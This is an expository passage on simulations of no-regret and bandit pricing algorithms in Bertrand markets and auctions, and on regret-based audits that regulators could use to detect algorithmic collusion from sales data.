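Regret guarantees limit the prices that learning sellers can reach in the long run, but they don't determine how fast ordinary learners approach those prices or which price they reach when several are possible. Simulations give some evidence on both questions, and in most of them the learners' speed matters at least as much as their regret guarantee.

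### How much slower a Blum–Mansour learner is

In *Hierarchies of No-regret Algorithms*, Xu, Yachbes and Zhang (2024) matched three kinds of player against one another in several two-player games: Hedge, the Blum–Mansour learner built from copies of Hedge, and a player that chooses at random. Each match lasted 1,000 rounds, and they averaged the results over 100 repetitions. Both learners first used the same learning rate, at which a loss of 1 halves an action's weight (η = ln 2 ≈ 0.69).

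With the same learning rate η, the Blum–Mansour learner starts out about N times slower than Hedge. Every action initially has probability 1/N, so the learner scales the payoffs of each copy of Hedge by 1/N, and the copy updates its weights as if its learning rate were η/N. Suppose one of 20 actions pays 1 more than the others in every round. If Hedge doubles that action's weight relative to the others in one round, Blum–Mansour takes about 20 rounds to do the same.

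One of the games is a first-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Both bidders value the item at 1 and bid in steps of 0.05, so a winning bid of b earns 1 − b. Bidding 0.80 is therefore equivalent to posting a price of 0.20 in the Bertrand pricing game with zero costs and constant demand, and the two players' profits add up to the average transaction price. The results of Xu and colleagues, converted to prices this way, are as follows.

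| Sellers | Average price, equal rates | Average price, Blum–Mansour rate 20 times Hedge's |
|---|---|---|
| Two Hedge learners | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| One of each | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Two Blum–Mansour learners | 0.28 | 0.16 |

Two sellers who price at random would average 0.32. At equal rates, the two Blum–Mansour learners averaged only slightly less over 1,000 rounds, although no correlated equilibrium on this grid has a price above 0.10. Their guarantee is weak this early because, for 20 actions and 1,000 rounds, it allows an average swap regret of about 0.24, even with constants dropped.

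Slow learning was profitable in this game. Against Hedge, a Blum–Mansour learner earned 0.11 per round, while a second Hedge learner earned only 0.07, because two fast learners compete their profits away sooner. Slow learning reduced earnings in other games, such as a second-price auction, where the winner pays the loser's bid and bidding the item's full value is always optimal. Hedge learned this first and earned 0.41 per round, while its Blum–Mansour opponent earned 0.01, because nobody else can make a profit once Hedge bids the full value of 1.

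Xu and colleagues conclude that switching from Hedge to Blum–Mansour usually lowers a player's own payoff and raises the opponent's. In the first-price auction, however, switching did not lower the player's own payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it made no difference, because both kinds of learner soon defected every time.

The game closest to the question of which equilibrium appears is Battle of the Sexes. Both players want to choose the same action, but the row player prefers A and the column player prefers B:

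| | Column plays A | Column plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays A** | 1, 0.1 | 0, 0 |
| **Row plays B** | 0, 0 | 0.1, 1 |

Both (A, A) and (B, B) are Nash equilibria, so low swap regret is compatible with either. When Hedge was the row player against a Blum–Mansour learner, its average payoff was 0.70 and its opponent's was 0.36. These averages imply that the players coordinated on A in about 67% of rounds and on B in about 29%. When both players used Hedge, they coordinated on A in about 44% of rounds and on B in about 54%.

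Here the slower learner, Blum–Mansour, adapted to the faster one, Hedge, whereas economists often expect the faster player to learn to respond to the slower one, giving the slower one the advantage. Both learners started by choosing at random, and Hedge settled on its preferred action before Blum–Mansour did. Xu and colleagues note that the slower learner would not end up adapting to the faster one if both started out strongly favouring their preferred actions.

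### Equalising the learning rates

Xu and colleagues multiplied the Blum–Mansour learner's η by N to separate the effect of speed from that of the regret guarantee. In Battle of the Sexes, where N is 2, this removed the learner's disadvantage. Over 1,000 repetitions, Hedge averaged 0.53 and the Blum–Mansour learner averaged 0.55.

In the auctions, where they set N to 20, the correction was too large, so the Blum–Mansour learners learned faster than Hedge and drove the price lower. The order also reversed in the second-price auction, with 0.16 for Blum–Mansour and 0.03 for Hedge. They also lowered Hedge's learning rate to about 0.1, which is why two Hedge learners have a higher average price in the second column of the table.

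A factor of N is right only while the learner plays all its actions equally often. Once it plays one action almost every time, that action's copy receives almost the full payoffs, and at the higher rate the copy can react up to N times as fast as Hedge. The mismatch is at most a factor of two with two actions but can reach a factor of 20 with 20 actions, so no single multiplier keeps the two learners at the same speed throughout a run. The corrected rate in the auctions was also about 2.1, while the earlier proof bounds swap regret only for η up to 1.

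Because the correction was imperfect, Xu and colleagues also looked for games in which the choice of algorithm mattered for reasons other than speed. They generated random payoff tables and compared Hedge with a rate-corrected Blum–Mansour learner, each playing second against Hedge. In games with two to five actions per player, their payoffs never differed by more than 0.1 per round. In a few games with seven actions, the difference was about 0.1 and persisted over many repetitions. Xu and colleagues publish two of these games, one in which Blum–Mansour earned more and one in which Hedge did.

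Xu and colleagues argue that a wrong learning rate cannot be the whole explanation, because the rates were the same in both games and the advantage went in opposite directions. This argument is weak because slow learning helped in the first-price auction and hurt in Battle of the Sexes, so a single mismatch in speed could also help in one seven-action game and hurt in another. They concede that it is unclear whether the differences come from the rates or from convergence to different equilibria. Varying the multiplier widely in the same game would help separate the two explanations, since an advantage that persisted at every multiplier would be hard to attribute to speed.

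For small games, they conjecture that Hedge and Blum–Mansour learners reach practically the same equilibria. Coarse correlated equilibria that are not correlated equilibria often require patterns of play that neither algorithm would naturally produce.

### Pricing runs with unequal costs

The main simulations of no-swap-regret sellers are by Maiti and colleagues. Two sellers choose from 100 prices, demand is constant, and seller 1 has zero cost. Each run lasts 10 million rounds, and the price frequencies are averaged over 100 random seeds. Both sellers get full-information feedback based on the price the rival posted. They run the same kind of algorithm, either Blum–Mansour with Hedge copies or regret matching.

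In a correlated equilibrium of this game, seller 2 earns nothing and the transaction price is at most seller 2's cost, c₂. Seller 1 would like the price to be as close to c₂ as possible. When c₂ was 0.50, the most common transaction price was indeed close to 0.50. But when c₂ was 1, the most common price was only about 0.80, and it changed with the relative speed of the two sellers:

| Learner | Speeds | Most common price when c₂ = 1 |
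|---|---|---|
| Blum–Mansour | Equal learning rates | 0.8 |
| Blum–Mansour | Seller 1 has the higher rate | 0.7 |
| Blum–Mansour | Seller 2 has the higher rate | 0.9 |
| Regret matching | Both update every round | 0.8 |
| Regret matching | Seller 2 holds each price for 20 rounds | 0.7 |
| Regret matching | Seller 1 holds each price for 20 rounds | 0.9 |

Regret matching has no learning rate, so Maiti and colleagues slowed a seller down by making it keep each price for 20 rounds before updating. Slowing one seller had the same effect as speeding up the other. With c₂ at 0.50, prices stayed near 0.50 in all these variations.

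Maiti and colleagues attribute the effect to how quickly each seller reacts. When seller 1 reacts faster, it undercuts seller 2 earlier, which keeps the price low. When seller 2 reacts faster, it moves sooner to high prices, where it avoids selling at a loss, which lets seller 1 charge more.

The payoffs at the start of a run with c₂ = 1 support this account. Both sellers begin by spreading their prices over the whole grid. Seller 1 then earns about q(1 − q) per round at a price of q, which is highest at 0.50. Seller 2 loses 1 − q on each sale at price q, so its average loss is about (1 − q)² per round. That is 0.81 at a price of 0.10 and 0.04 at 0.80. Seller 2 therefore stops using the lowest prices quickly and the higher ones slowly. As it does, seller 1 can raise its price without losing sales.

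This process stops when seller 1 settles on a price, because seller 2 then sells nothing at any higher price and has no reason to move further up. If seller 1 settles early, many of seller 2's prices are still only a little above seller 1's, so seller 1 would risk losing sales by charging more. The price is higher when seller 1 settles late, because seller 2 has already moved up.

### Which prices can last

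Maiti and colleagues also argue that prices cannot settle just anywhere below c₂. Suppose seller 1 always posts p and c₂ is 1. Seller 2 loses money at prices below p and earns nothing at prices above it. They assume that it then spreads its prices evenly above p. If we ignore the grid, a price q between p and 1 sells with probability (1 − q)/(1 − p), so seller 1 would earn

q(1 − q)/(1 − p).

This is highest at q = 1/2. If p is at least 1/2, seller 1 earns less at any higher price and keeps its current price. If p is below 1/2, it earns more by raising its price to 1/2.

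Maiti and colleagues instead put the lowest sustainable price at roughly 2/3 and do not show the calculation. Ties can account for the difference. On a grid of k prices, seller 2 chooses evenly among the k(1 − p) prices above p. If seller 1 moves up by one step, it never loses a sale outright. At worst it ties, and still serves half the market. Its gain from the step is

1/k − (p + 1/k) / (2k(1 − p)),

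which is positive whenever p is below 2/3 − 1/(3k). With 100 prices, seller 1 gains by moving up from any price up to 0.66. At 0.60, for instance, seller 2 has 40 higher prices to choose from. A price of 0.61 would tie one time in 40 and earn 0.6024 on average, slightly more than 0.60. Seller 2 would then lose money whenever it posted 0.61, so it would abandon that price too, and seller 1 could take another step. At 0.80, a step up to 0.81 would lower seller 1's profit to 0.79.

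Seller 1 has very little to gain between 1/2 and 2/3, at most 0.005 per round with 100 prices, so a price in that range could last a long time. Maiti and colleagues use learning rates of order 1/√T, which is about 0.0003 for 10 million rounds if the constant is 1. At that rate, the weight on 0.61 would take about 1.3 million rounds to grow by a factor of e relative to the weight on 0.60, and later steps would be even slower.

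The prices in the simulations, about 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, are all above both thresholds. They are consistent with the argument but test it only weakly, because it allows any price from the threshold up to 1. The argument better explains the runs with c₂ = 0.50, where no price above about 0.50 can be part of a correlated equilibrium and seller 1 would gain by charging more at prices well below 0.50. The learning rates can therefore have little effect on the price in those runs.

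Two predictions follow from the same reasoning, which Maiti and colleagues could have tested but did not report. Learning rates should start to matter only when c₂ is clearly above 2/3. With c₂ = 1, even a very fast seller 1 should not push the price far below that level for long. The runs by Maiti and colleagues cover only c₂ = 0.50 and c₂ = 1.

The assumption that seller 2 spreads its prices evenly holds only approximately for learners built from Hedge. A price of 0.71 loses 0.29 in every early round in which seller 1 charges more. Once seller 1 settles at 0.70, both 0.71 and 0.99 earn nothing, so 0.71 never regains the weight it lost relative to 0.99. Seller 2 therefore chooses prices near the top of the grid more often, which makes it safer for seller 1 to charge slightly more.

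For seller 1 to have no reason to raise its price one step above p, seller 2 must post that higher price with probability at least 2/(kp + 1). This minimum falls as p rises.

| Seller 1's price | Needed probability of the next price up | Probability if seller 2 spreads evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 2.8% | 3.3% |
| 0.80 | 2.5% | 5% |
| 0.90 | 2.2% | 10% |

A price of 0.70 would stop being stable if seller 2 posted 0.71 about 16% less often than under an even spread. A price of 0.90 would remain stable under much larger departures from an even spread. With Hedge-based learners, the lowest price that lasts may therefore be somewhat above 2/3, and prices in the runs with a faster seller 1 were already close to that minimum.

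In these runs, the sellers never charged more than seller 1 would on its own, whatever their learning rates. A seller with a cost of 1 can't make a profit at any price on the grid, but its presence lowered the price from the 1 that seller 1 would charge alone to about 0.80. With equal costs, prices in a correlated equilibrium are at most two grid steps above cost, so the sellers' relative learning speeds can mainly affect how long high prices last. Maiti and colleagues report no runs of no-swap-regret learners with equal costs. The nearest evidence is the auction that Xu and colleagues simulated, with a coarser grid and only 1,000 rounds.

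### Differences between runs

Maiti and colleagues report price frequencies averaged over 100 seeds, so a peak at 0.80 could mean that every run settled there or that different runs settled at different prices. In their plots of individual runs, two seeds gave similar price paths with Blum–Mansour learners. With regret matching, the paths from two seeds differed visibly and appeared to settle at different prices. Two seeds are too few to measure the spread, but they suggest that 0.80 is a typical outcome for regret matching, not a price that every pair of sellers reaches.

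Maiti and colleagues attribute the difference to luck in the early rounds. At a learning rate of 0.0003, 100 rounds can change the ratio between a Hedge copy's weights by at most about 3%, so the effects of individual random draws average out. In regret matching, the average regrets change most in the first rounds, so a few early draws can send it in a different direction.

Simple regret matching tends to repeat its last action, which may add to this. Seller 2 has no regret at a price where it has never made a loss, so it can stay there for a very long time instead of spreading its prices evenly. Seller 1's best reply is then one step lower, so it moves towards 0.74 if seller 2 happens to stop at 0.75, or towards 0.89 if seller 2 stops at 0.90. The argument for a lower limit of 1/2 or 2/3 relies on an even spread, so it doesn't directly apply to regret matching.

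### Other learning algorithms

Simulations show that learning algorithms often don't need a swap-regret guarantee to reach competitive prices. Nisan and Zerah ran two algorithms that lack one, Hedge and follow-the-perturbed-leader, in the benchmark market with logit demand. Follow-the-perturbed-leader adds random noise to each price's past total profit and picks the price with the highest result. With 15 prices, a learning rate of 0.005 and a million rounds, both algorithms settled at the competitive price of about 1.47. Both are domination-avoiding, which is enough to rule out high prices in this market.

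Q-learning behaves differently in the same market. A Q-learning seller estimates the long-run value of each price, given the prices both sellers posted in the previous round. In simulations by Calvano and colleagues in 2020, two such sellers typically captured about 70% of the difference between competitive and joint monopoly profits. They did so because Q-learning counts future profits. A seller can learn that a price cut today leads to lower prices tomorrow, and so pass up the immediate gain. Sellers who stay at a high price for this reason have high swap regret. Memory alone doesn't explain the high profits, since Nisan and Zerah prove that Hedge would still avoid dominated prices if it ran a separate copy for each possible pair of previous prices.

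Bichler and colleagues tested sellers who see only the profit from the price they posted. Their experiments cover five two-seller markets with all-or-nothing, linear and logit demand, two of them with different costs or products for the two sellers. Each seller had 21 prices, and each experiment ran for 250,000 rounds with ten seeds. They compared four bandit algorithms:

- Exp3 with a fixed rate of exploration.
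- ε-greedy, which usually picks the best price so far and sometimes a random one.
- Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible profit for each price from its current beliefs and picks the highest.
- Upper confidence bound (UCB), which adds a bonus to the estimated profit of prices it has rarely tried.

Every pairing except UCB against itself ended close to the competitive price. When UCB played itself, prices and profits stayed high in all the demand models, though they varied a great deal between runs. Among pairings of different algorithms, UCB against ε-greedy ended with the highest prices, only slightly above the competitive level.

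UCB makes few or no random choices, so two copies tend to try the same prices at the same time. Each then mostly observes what a high price earns when its rival also charges a high price, and rarely learns how much it could gain by undercutting. Hansen and others, cited by Bichler and colleagues, found that UCB sellers explored in this correlated way when their profits contained little noise. Two sellers of identical products who stay at a high price in this way have high swap regret.

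These experiments also show that convergence can be much faster than worst-case bounds. With linear demand and full information, Hedge reached its final price within a few rounds. The version of Exp3 for which Bichler and colleagues prove convergence took noticeably longer, because it observes only its own profit and keeps exploring for a long time. They consider that version too slow for practical use, so their main experiments used a faster variant that their proof doesn't cover.

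### Three or more sellers

No published simulation appears to test no-swap-regret learners in a Bertrand game with three or more sellers. A possible exception is *A Competition-based Pricing Strategy in Cloud Markets using Regret Minimization Techniques* (2023), in which cloud providers set prices with a regret-minimising procedure intended to reach a correlated equilibrium. The theorem that two no-swap-regret learners are enough to keep prices low in a larger market therefore has little or no support from simulation so far.

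Bichler and colleagues tested bandit algorithms in markets with linear demand, varying the number of sellers from two to ten. UCB sellers charged high prices, but these fell sharply once there were more than three of them. This is consistent with high prices usually being harder to sustain in markets with more sellers. However, UCB sellers can have high swap regret, so the result is not evidence about no-swap-regret learners.

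It would be useful to simulate sellers with unequal costs, because the even-spread argument gives a definite prediction for them. Suppose seller 1 has zero cost, and each of the other m − 1 sellers has a cost of 1 and spreads its prices evenly and independently between p and 1. If seller 1 raises its price above p, any of the others might undercut it. Ignoring the grid, seller 1 sells at a price q with probability ((1 − q)/(1 − p)) to the power m − 1, so it has no reason to leave p if p is at least 1/m. Allowing for ties on a fine grid raises this threshold to 2/(m + 1).

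| Number of sellers | Lowest lasting price, ignoring ties | Lowest lasting price, with ties |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

Each extra high-cost seller would widen the range of prices that can last, even though none of them makes a sale. With five sellers, relative learning speeds could in principle move the price anywhere from about 0.33 to 1.

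## Testing sellers' data for low swap regret

A researcher running a simulation knows every seller's cost and what every price would have earned, but a regulator has only the seller's records, which show how much sold at the price charged. To measure swap regret from these records, the regulator must estimate sales at the other prices and allow for a cost it doesn't know. Hartline, Long and Zhang designed an audit that does both without using the seller's code or its rivals' prices.

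### Estimating sales at prices not charged

For each round, the seller's transcript must contain the probability it assigned to each price, the price it drew, and the quantity it sold at that price. Cryptographic methods can let the seller prove that it drew the price from the stated distribution.

Like Exp3, the audit divides the quantity sold by the probability with which the seller chose the price charged, and it enters zero for every other price. The resulting estimates of the quantity sold at each price are correct on average.

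Let πₜ(p) be the probability of price p in round t, x̂ₜ(p) the estimated sales at that price, and c the cost per unit. The estimated gain per round from replacing p with q is

(1/T) Σₜ πₜ(p) [(q − c) x̂ₜ(q) − (p − c) x̂ₜ(p)].

The audit finds the best replacement q for each price p and adds up the gains. Suppose a seller with a cost of 0.10 posts 0.50 with probability 0.9 and 0.40 with probability 0.1, and would sell 0.5 units at the first price and 0.6 at the second. It earns 0.20 per round at 0.50 and 0.18 at 0.40. Replacing 0.40 with 0.50 would gain 0.02 in a tenth of the rounds, so swap regret is 0.002 per round. If the seller posted 0.40 only to make its records informative enough to audit, doing so reduced its average profit by 0.002 per round.

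### Searching over plausible costs

The regulator knows only a range that contains the seller's cost, c. The audit calculates the estimated regret for every cost in the range and uses the lowest result, which favors the seller. This minimum is easy to find because each replacement's gain is linear in c, so total regret is a convex function of c made of straight segments.

Suppose a seller with zero cost faces demand of 1 − p and always charges 0.60. It earns 0.24, while the best price, 0.50, would earn 0.25, so its regret is 0.01. But 0.60 is the best price for a seller with a cost of 0.20. The measured regret is therefore zero if the regulator's range of possible costs includes 0.20, and 0.0025 if the range stops at 0.10.

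Price changes without a good reason are harder to reconcile with low regret, because the search must fit a single cost to all the prices. If the seller charges 0.60 in half the rounds and 0.80 in the other half, with the same demand throughout, the first price fits a cost of 0.20 and the second a cost of 0.60. The single cost that minimizes regret is 0.40, which still leaves a regret of 0.01. The audit is therefore better at detecting unexplained price changes than at detecting a steady price that is too high.

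### The pass rule and the data it needs

The regulator chooses a target regret r and an acceptable chance of error δ. The seller passes if its estimated regret plus an error margin is at most 2r. When the highest price is 1 and the seller gives every price a probability of at least ρ in every round, the margin is at most

k (1/ρ + 1) √(2 ln(2k²/δ) / T).

With enough data, a seller whose true regret is at most r passes, and a seller whose regret is at least 2r at every plausible cost fails, each with probability at least 1 − δ. A seller between these levels may pass or fail. The margin is large for a seller that rarely experiments, so a seller can't pass by keeping its records uninformative.

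To pass reliably, a seller with regret r needs a margin of at most r/2, because its estimate may be too high by the size of the margin and the audit then adds the margin again. This requires

T ≥ 8 ln(2k²/δ) (k/r)² (1/ρ + 1)².

The theorems in the 2024 paper and its 2025 successor state a quarter of this number, which corresponds to a margin of r, but their proofs use a margin of r/2. With ten prices, ρ = 0.01, r = 0.05 and δ = 5%, the formula gives 27 billion rounds, or about 860 years at one price per second.

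Any no-swap-regret learner can produce suitable records by posting a uniformly random price in a share kρ of rounds and running as usual in the rest. Hartline, Long and Zhang prove that this adds at most kρ to the learner's regret. This bound is useful only if kρ is well below the target r, but in the example kρ is 0.10, twice the target. Setting kρ to half of r would raise the number of rounds required to about 430 billion. If ρ is proportional to r/k, that number grows roughly as (k/r)⁴.

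The bound is very cautious because it allows for the largest error a single round could cause, rather than the typical error, and for errors at all k prices at once. Hartline, Wang and Zhang acknowledge that the requirement is large and see the audit as most suitable for online markets with very frequent sales.

### Prices the seller never tries

The original audit cannot assess a seller that gives some price zero probability. Many sellers do this for harmless reasons, such as preferring 2.99 to 3.00. Hartline, Wang and Zhang's refinement therefore tests whether the seller's pessimistic regret, the highest regret compatible with the data, is low.

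The audit relies on demand never rising with price. If the seller had no chance of posting a price in some round, the audit assumes that price would have sold as much as the next lower price the seller might have posted. If there is no lower one, it assumes sales of 1, the maximum. A seller that posts 2.99 but never 3.00 therefore adds at most one cent per unit sold to its measured regret.

A seller that never experiments still fails a strict test, even if its price is the best possible one. Suppose it always posts 0.50 and sells 0.5 units per round. Its records don't rule out selling 0.5 units at a price of 1, which would have earned 0.25 more per round whatever its cost. To pass, the seller must show that higher prices lose enough sales.

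Hartline, Wang and Zhang prove that no audit can be more lenient about missing data and still reliably catch sellers with high regret. They also show that a regulator can do without recorded probabilities if the seller changes them slowly, as Hedge does with a small learning rate. The regulator estimates them from how often each price appears within a short period. But there is no test yet for whether a seller's probabilities change slowly.

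Both versions assess one run of an algorithm, not the algorithm itself. A seller that tosses a coin to choose between a competitive and a collusive program can pass if the competitive one comes up. Hartline, Wang and Zhang prove that no test based only on the seller's data can consistently estimate the algorithm's regret averaged over such hidden choices.

### A Q-learning seller that appears competitive

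Hartline, Wang and Zhang simulated two sellers with costs of 0.10 and 0.20 and 19 possible prices from 0.05 to 0.95. Each buyer's values for the two products were independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Both sellers used a form of Q-learning that keeps no record of past prices and tries a random price 1% of the time. Each of the 100 simulations lasted a million rounds.

Most runs ended with prices of 0.60 and 0.65, compared with 0.50 and 0.55 in the most profitable correlated equilibrium. The higher prices raised the first seller's profit only from 0.159 to 0.169 per round, so the regret that a test must detect is small.

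The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.10 and about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.30. The text uses a threshold of 0.006, so the seller fails if the regulator knows its cost and passes if the regulator considers 0.30 plausible. A figure caption gives the threshold as 0.06, but this must be a mistake, because the seller would then pass at its true cost too.

The demand model shows why a higher cost makes the price look right. When the second seller charges 0.65, the first seller's options are:

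| First seller's price | Units sold | Profit if cost is 0.10 | Profit if cost is 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.439 | 0.176 | 0.088 |
| 0.55 | 0.389 | 0.175 | 0.097 |
| 0.60 | 0.339 | 0.169 | 0.102 |
| 0.65 | 0.289 | 0.159 | 0.101 |

At the true cost, the seller could gain about 0.006 by charging 0.50. Its best price would be 0.60 if its cost were 0.30, or anywhere between about 0.21 and 0.31. More data would not solve this problem. In longer runs, regret at the true cost stayed positive, while regret at an assumed cost of 0.25 vanished except for the loss from random exploration.

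The comparison with 0.006 leaves out the error margin. This seller's margin is about 150 after a million rounds, while no price in the market exceeds 0.95. Under the formal rule, the seller would fail at every assumed cost, and so would a perfectly competitive seller that explored as rarely. The formula requires more than 2 × 10¹⁵ rounds even with r set to 0.006.

A rough calculation gives a less extreme estimate. Once the seller has settled on 0.60, it tries 0.50 about 530 times in a million rounds. Because that number varies by chance, the estimated profit at 0.50 has a standard error of about 0.008, which is larger than the threshold. Reducing the error to 0.001 would take about 60 million rounds, which is far below the proven requirement but still many more price changes than most shops make.

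To remedy this, Hartline, Wang and Zhang propose investigating which costs are reasonable in the market in question. In American antitrust law, this would combine a per se rule, which prohibits conduct without examining its effects, with a rule-of-reason inquiry, which considers context. Companies that supply pricing software could also be required to record the cost each client enters. This would catch an algorithm that reaches high prices despite having the correct cost, but not a seller that enters a false cost.

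### What a pass implies about the market price

Passing the test is evidence that, for some plausible cost, the seller could not have earned much more by consistently replacing one of its prices with another, given what its rivals did. A seller can fail because its algorithm is poor or because it experimented too little, so failing does not prove collusion.

A seller can pass the test in a market with high prices, because a rival without low swap regret can keep them high, as in Maiti and colleagues' two-seller example. This limitation is part of the dispute over using low swap regret as a standard of conduct.

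If both sellers in a Bertrand game have vanishing regret at their inferred costs, the undercutting argument limits the transaction price to two grid steps above the higher of those costs. But the inferred costs may be wrong. Two sellers with zero costs who always tie at 0.80 on a grid of 100 prices each have a regret of 0.39 per round. If their costs were assumed to be 0.78, neither would gain by undercutting, so both would have zero regret. The highest cost in the regulator's range therefore largely determines how high the price can be without either seller failing the test.

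Some lawmakers have instead tried to stop pricing algorithms from exchanging information. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, argue that such a ban would also rule out competitive learners. In their example, a learner's three actions have payoffs of 1/2, −1 and 0 in the first half of the game and −1, 1 and 0 in the second. No fixed action earns more than 0 overall. A no-swap-regret learner must play the first action in the first half, since the payoffs might never change, and must mostly abandon it before its losses in the second half cancel those gains. It earns at least 1/4 per round, up to a vanishing error.

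The learner's actions now give information about which half it is in. Hartline, Wang and Zhang prove that similar correlations arise in some games between a no-swap-regret learner and an opponent that adjusts gradually, such as Hedge. They therefore favour judging algorithms by testing their sales data, legally protecting those that pass, and scrutinising shared software suppliers more closely.

A regulator that can inspect a seller's algorithm can also look for signs of collusion in the structure of its pricing strategy. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) does this by representing the strategy as a graph, without using demand data or a benchmark price. Three measures of the graph's structure had correlations of 0.57 to 0.67 in absolute value with how collusive the resulting profits were. This method avoids the need to guess the seller's cost, but correlations of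 this size would leave many individual cases unclear.

### Real sales data

Nobody appears to have applied either version of the audit to real sales data. The 2024 paper is theoretical, and the 2025 paper tests its method only on simulated sellers.

The closest work on real sellers concerns procurement auctions, where firms bid to supply a buyer. Hartline, Long and Zhang describe a test by Chassang and colleagues (2022) that uses regret-like measures to look for uncompetitive bidding in auction records. This test has an advantage over the pricing audit because the analyst knows the auction rules and all the bids, and can therefore work out who would have won if a firm had bid differently.

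The method of searching over costs comes from research on buyers. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, inferred how much advertisers valued clicks in search-engine auctions by assuming that their bids had low external regret. Nisan and Noti (2017), in *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games*, tested this approach on data from human players. Averaging over all possible values, with more weight on those with low regret, gave more accurate estimates than choosing the value with the lowest regret. This suggests that the pricing audit should not treat the lowest-regret cost as the seller's actual cost.

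Economists have data on algorithmic pricing in actual markets. Assad and colleagues, for example, linked its adoption by German petrol stations to higher margins. But a regulator can't calculate swap regret from margins alone. An audit would also need the quantity sold at each price and either the probabilities with which the seller chose its prices or evidence that those probabilities changed slowly. It also assumes a constant unit cost, which would be unrealistic for petrol unless the regulator could adjust for changes in the wholesale price.
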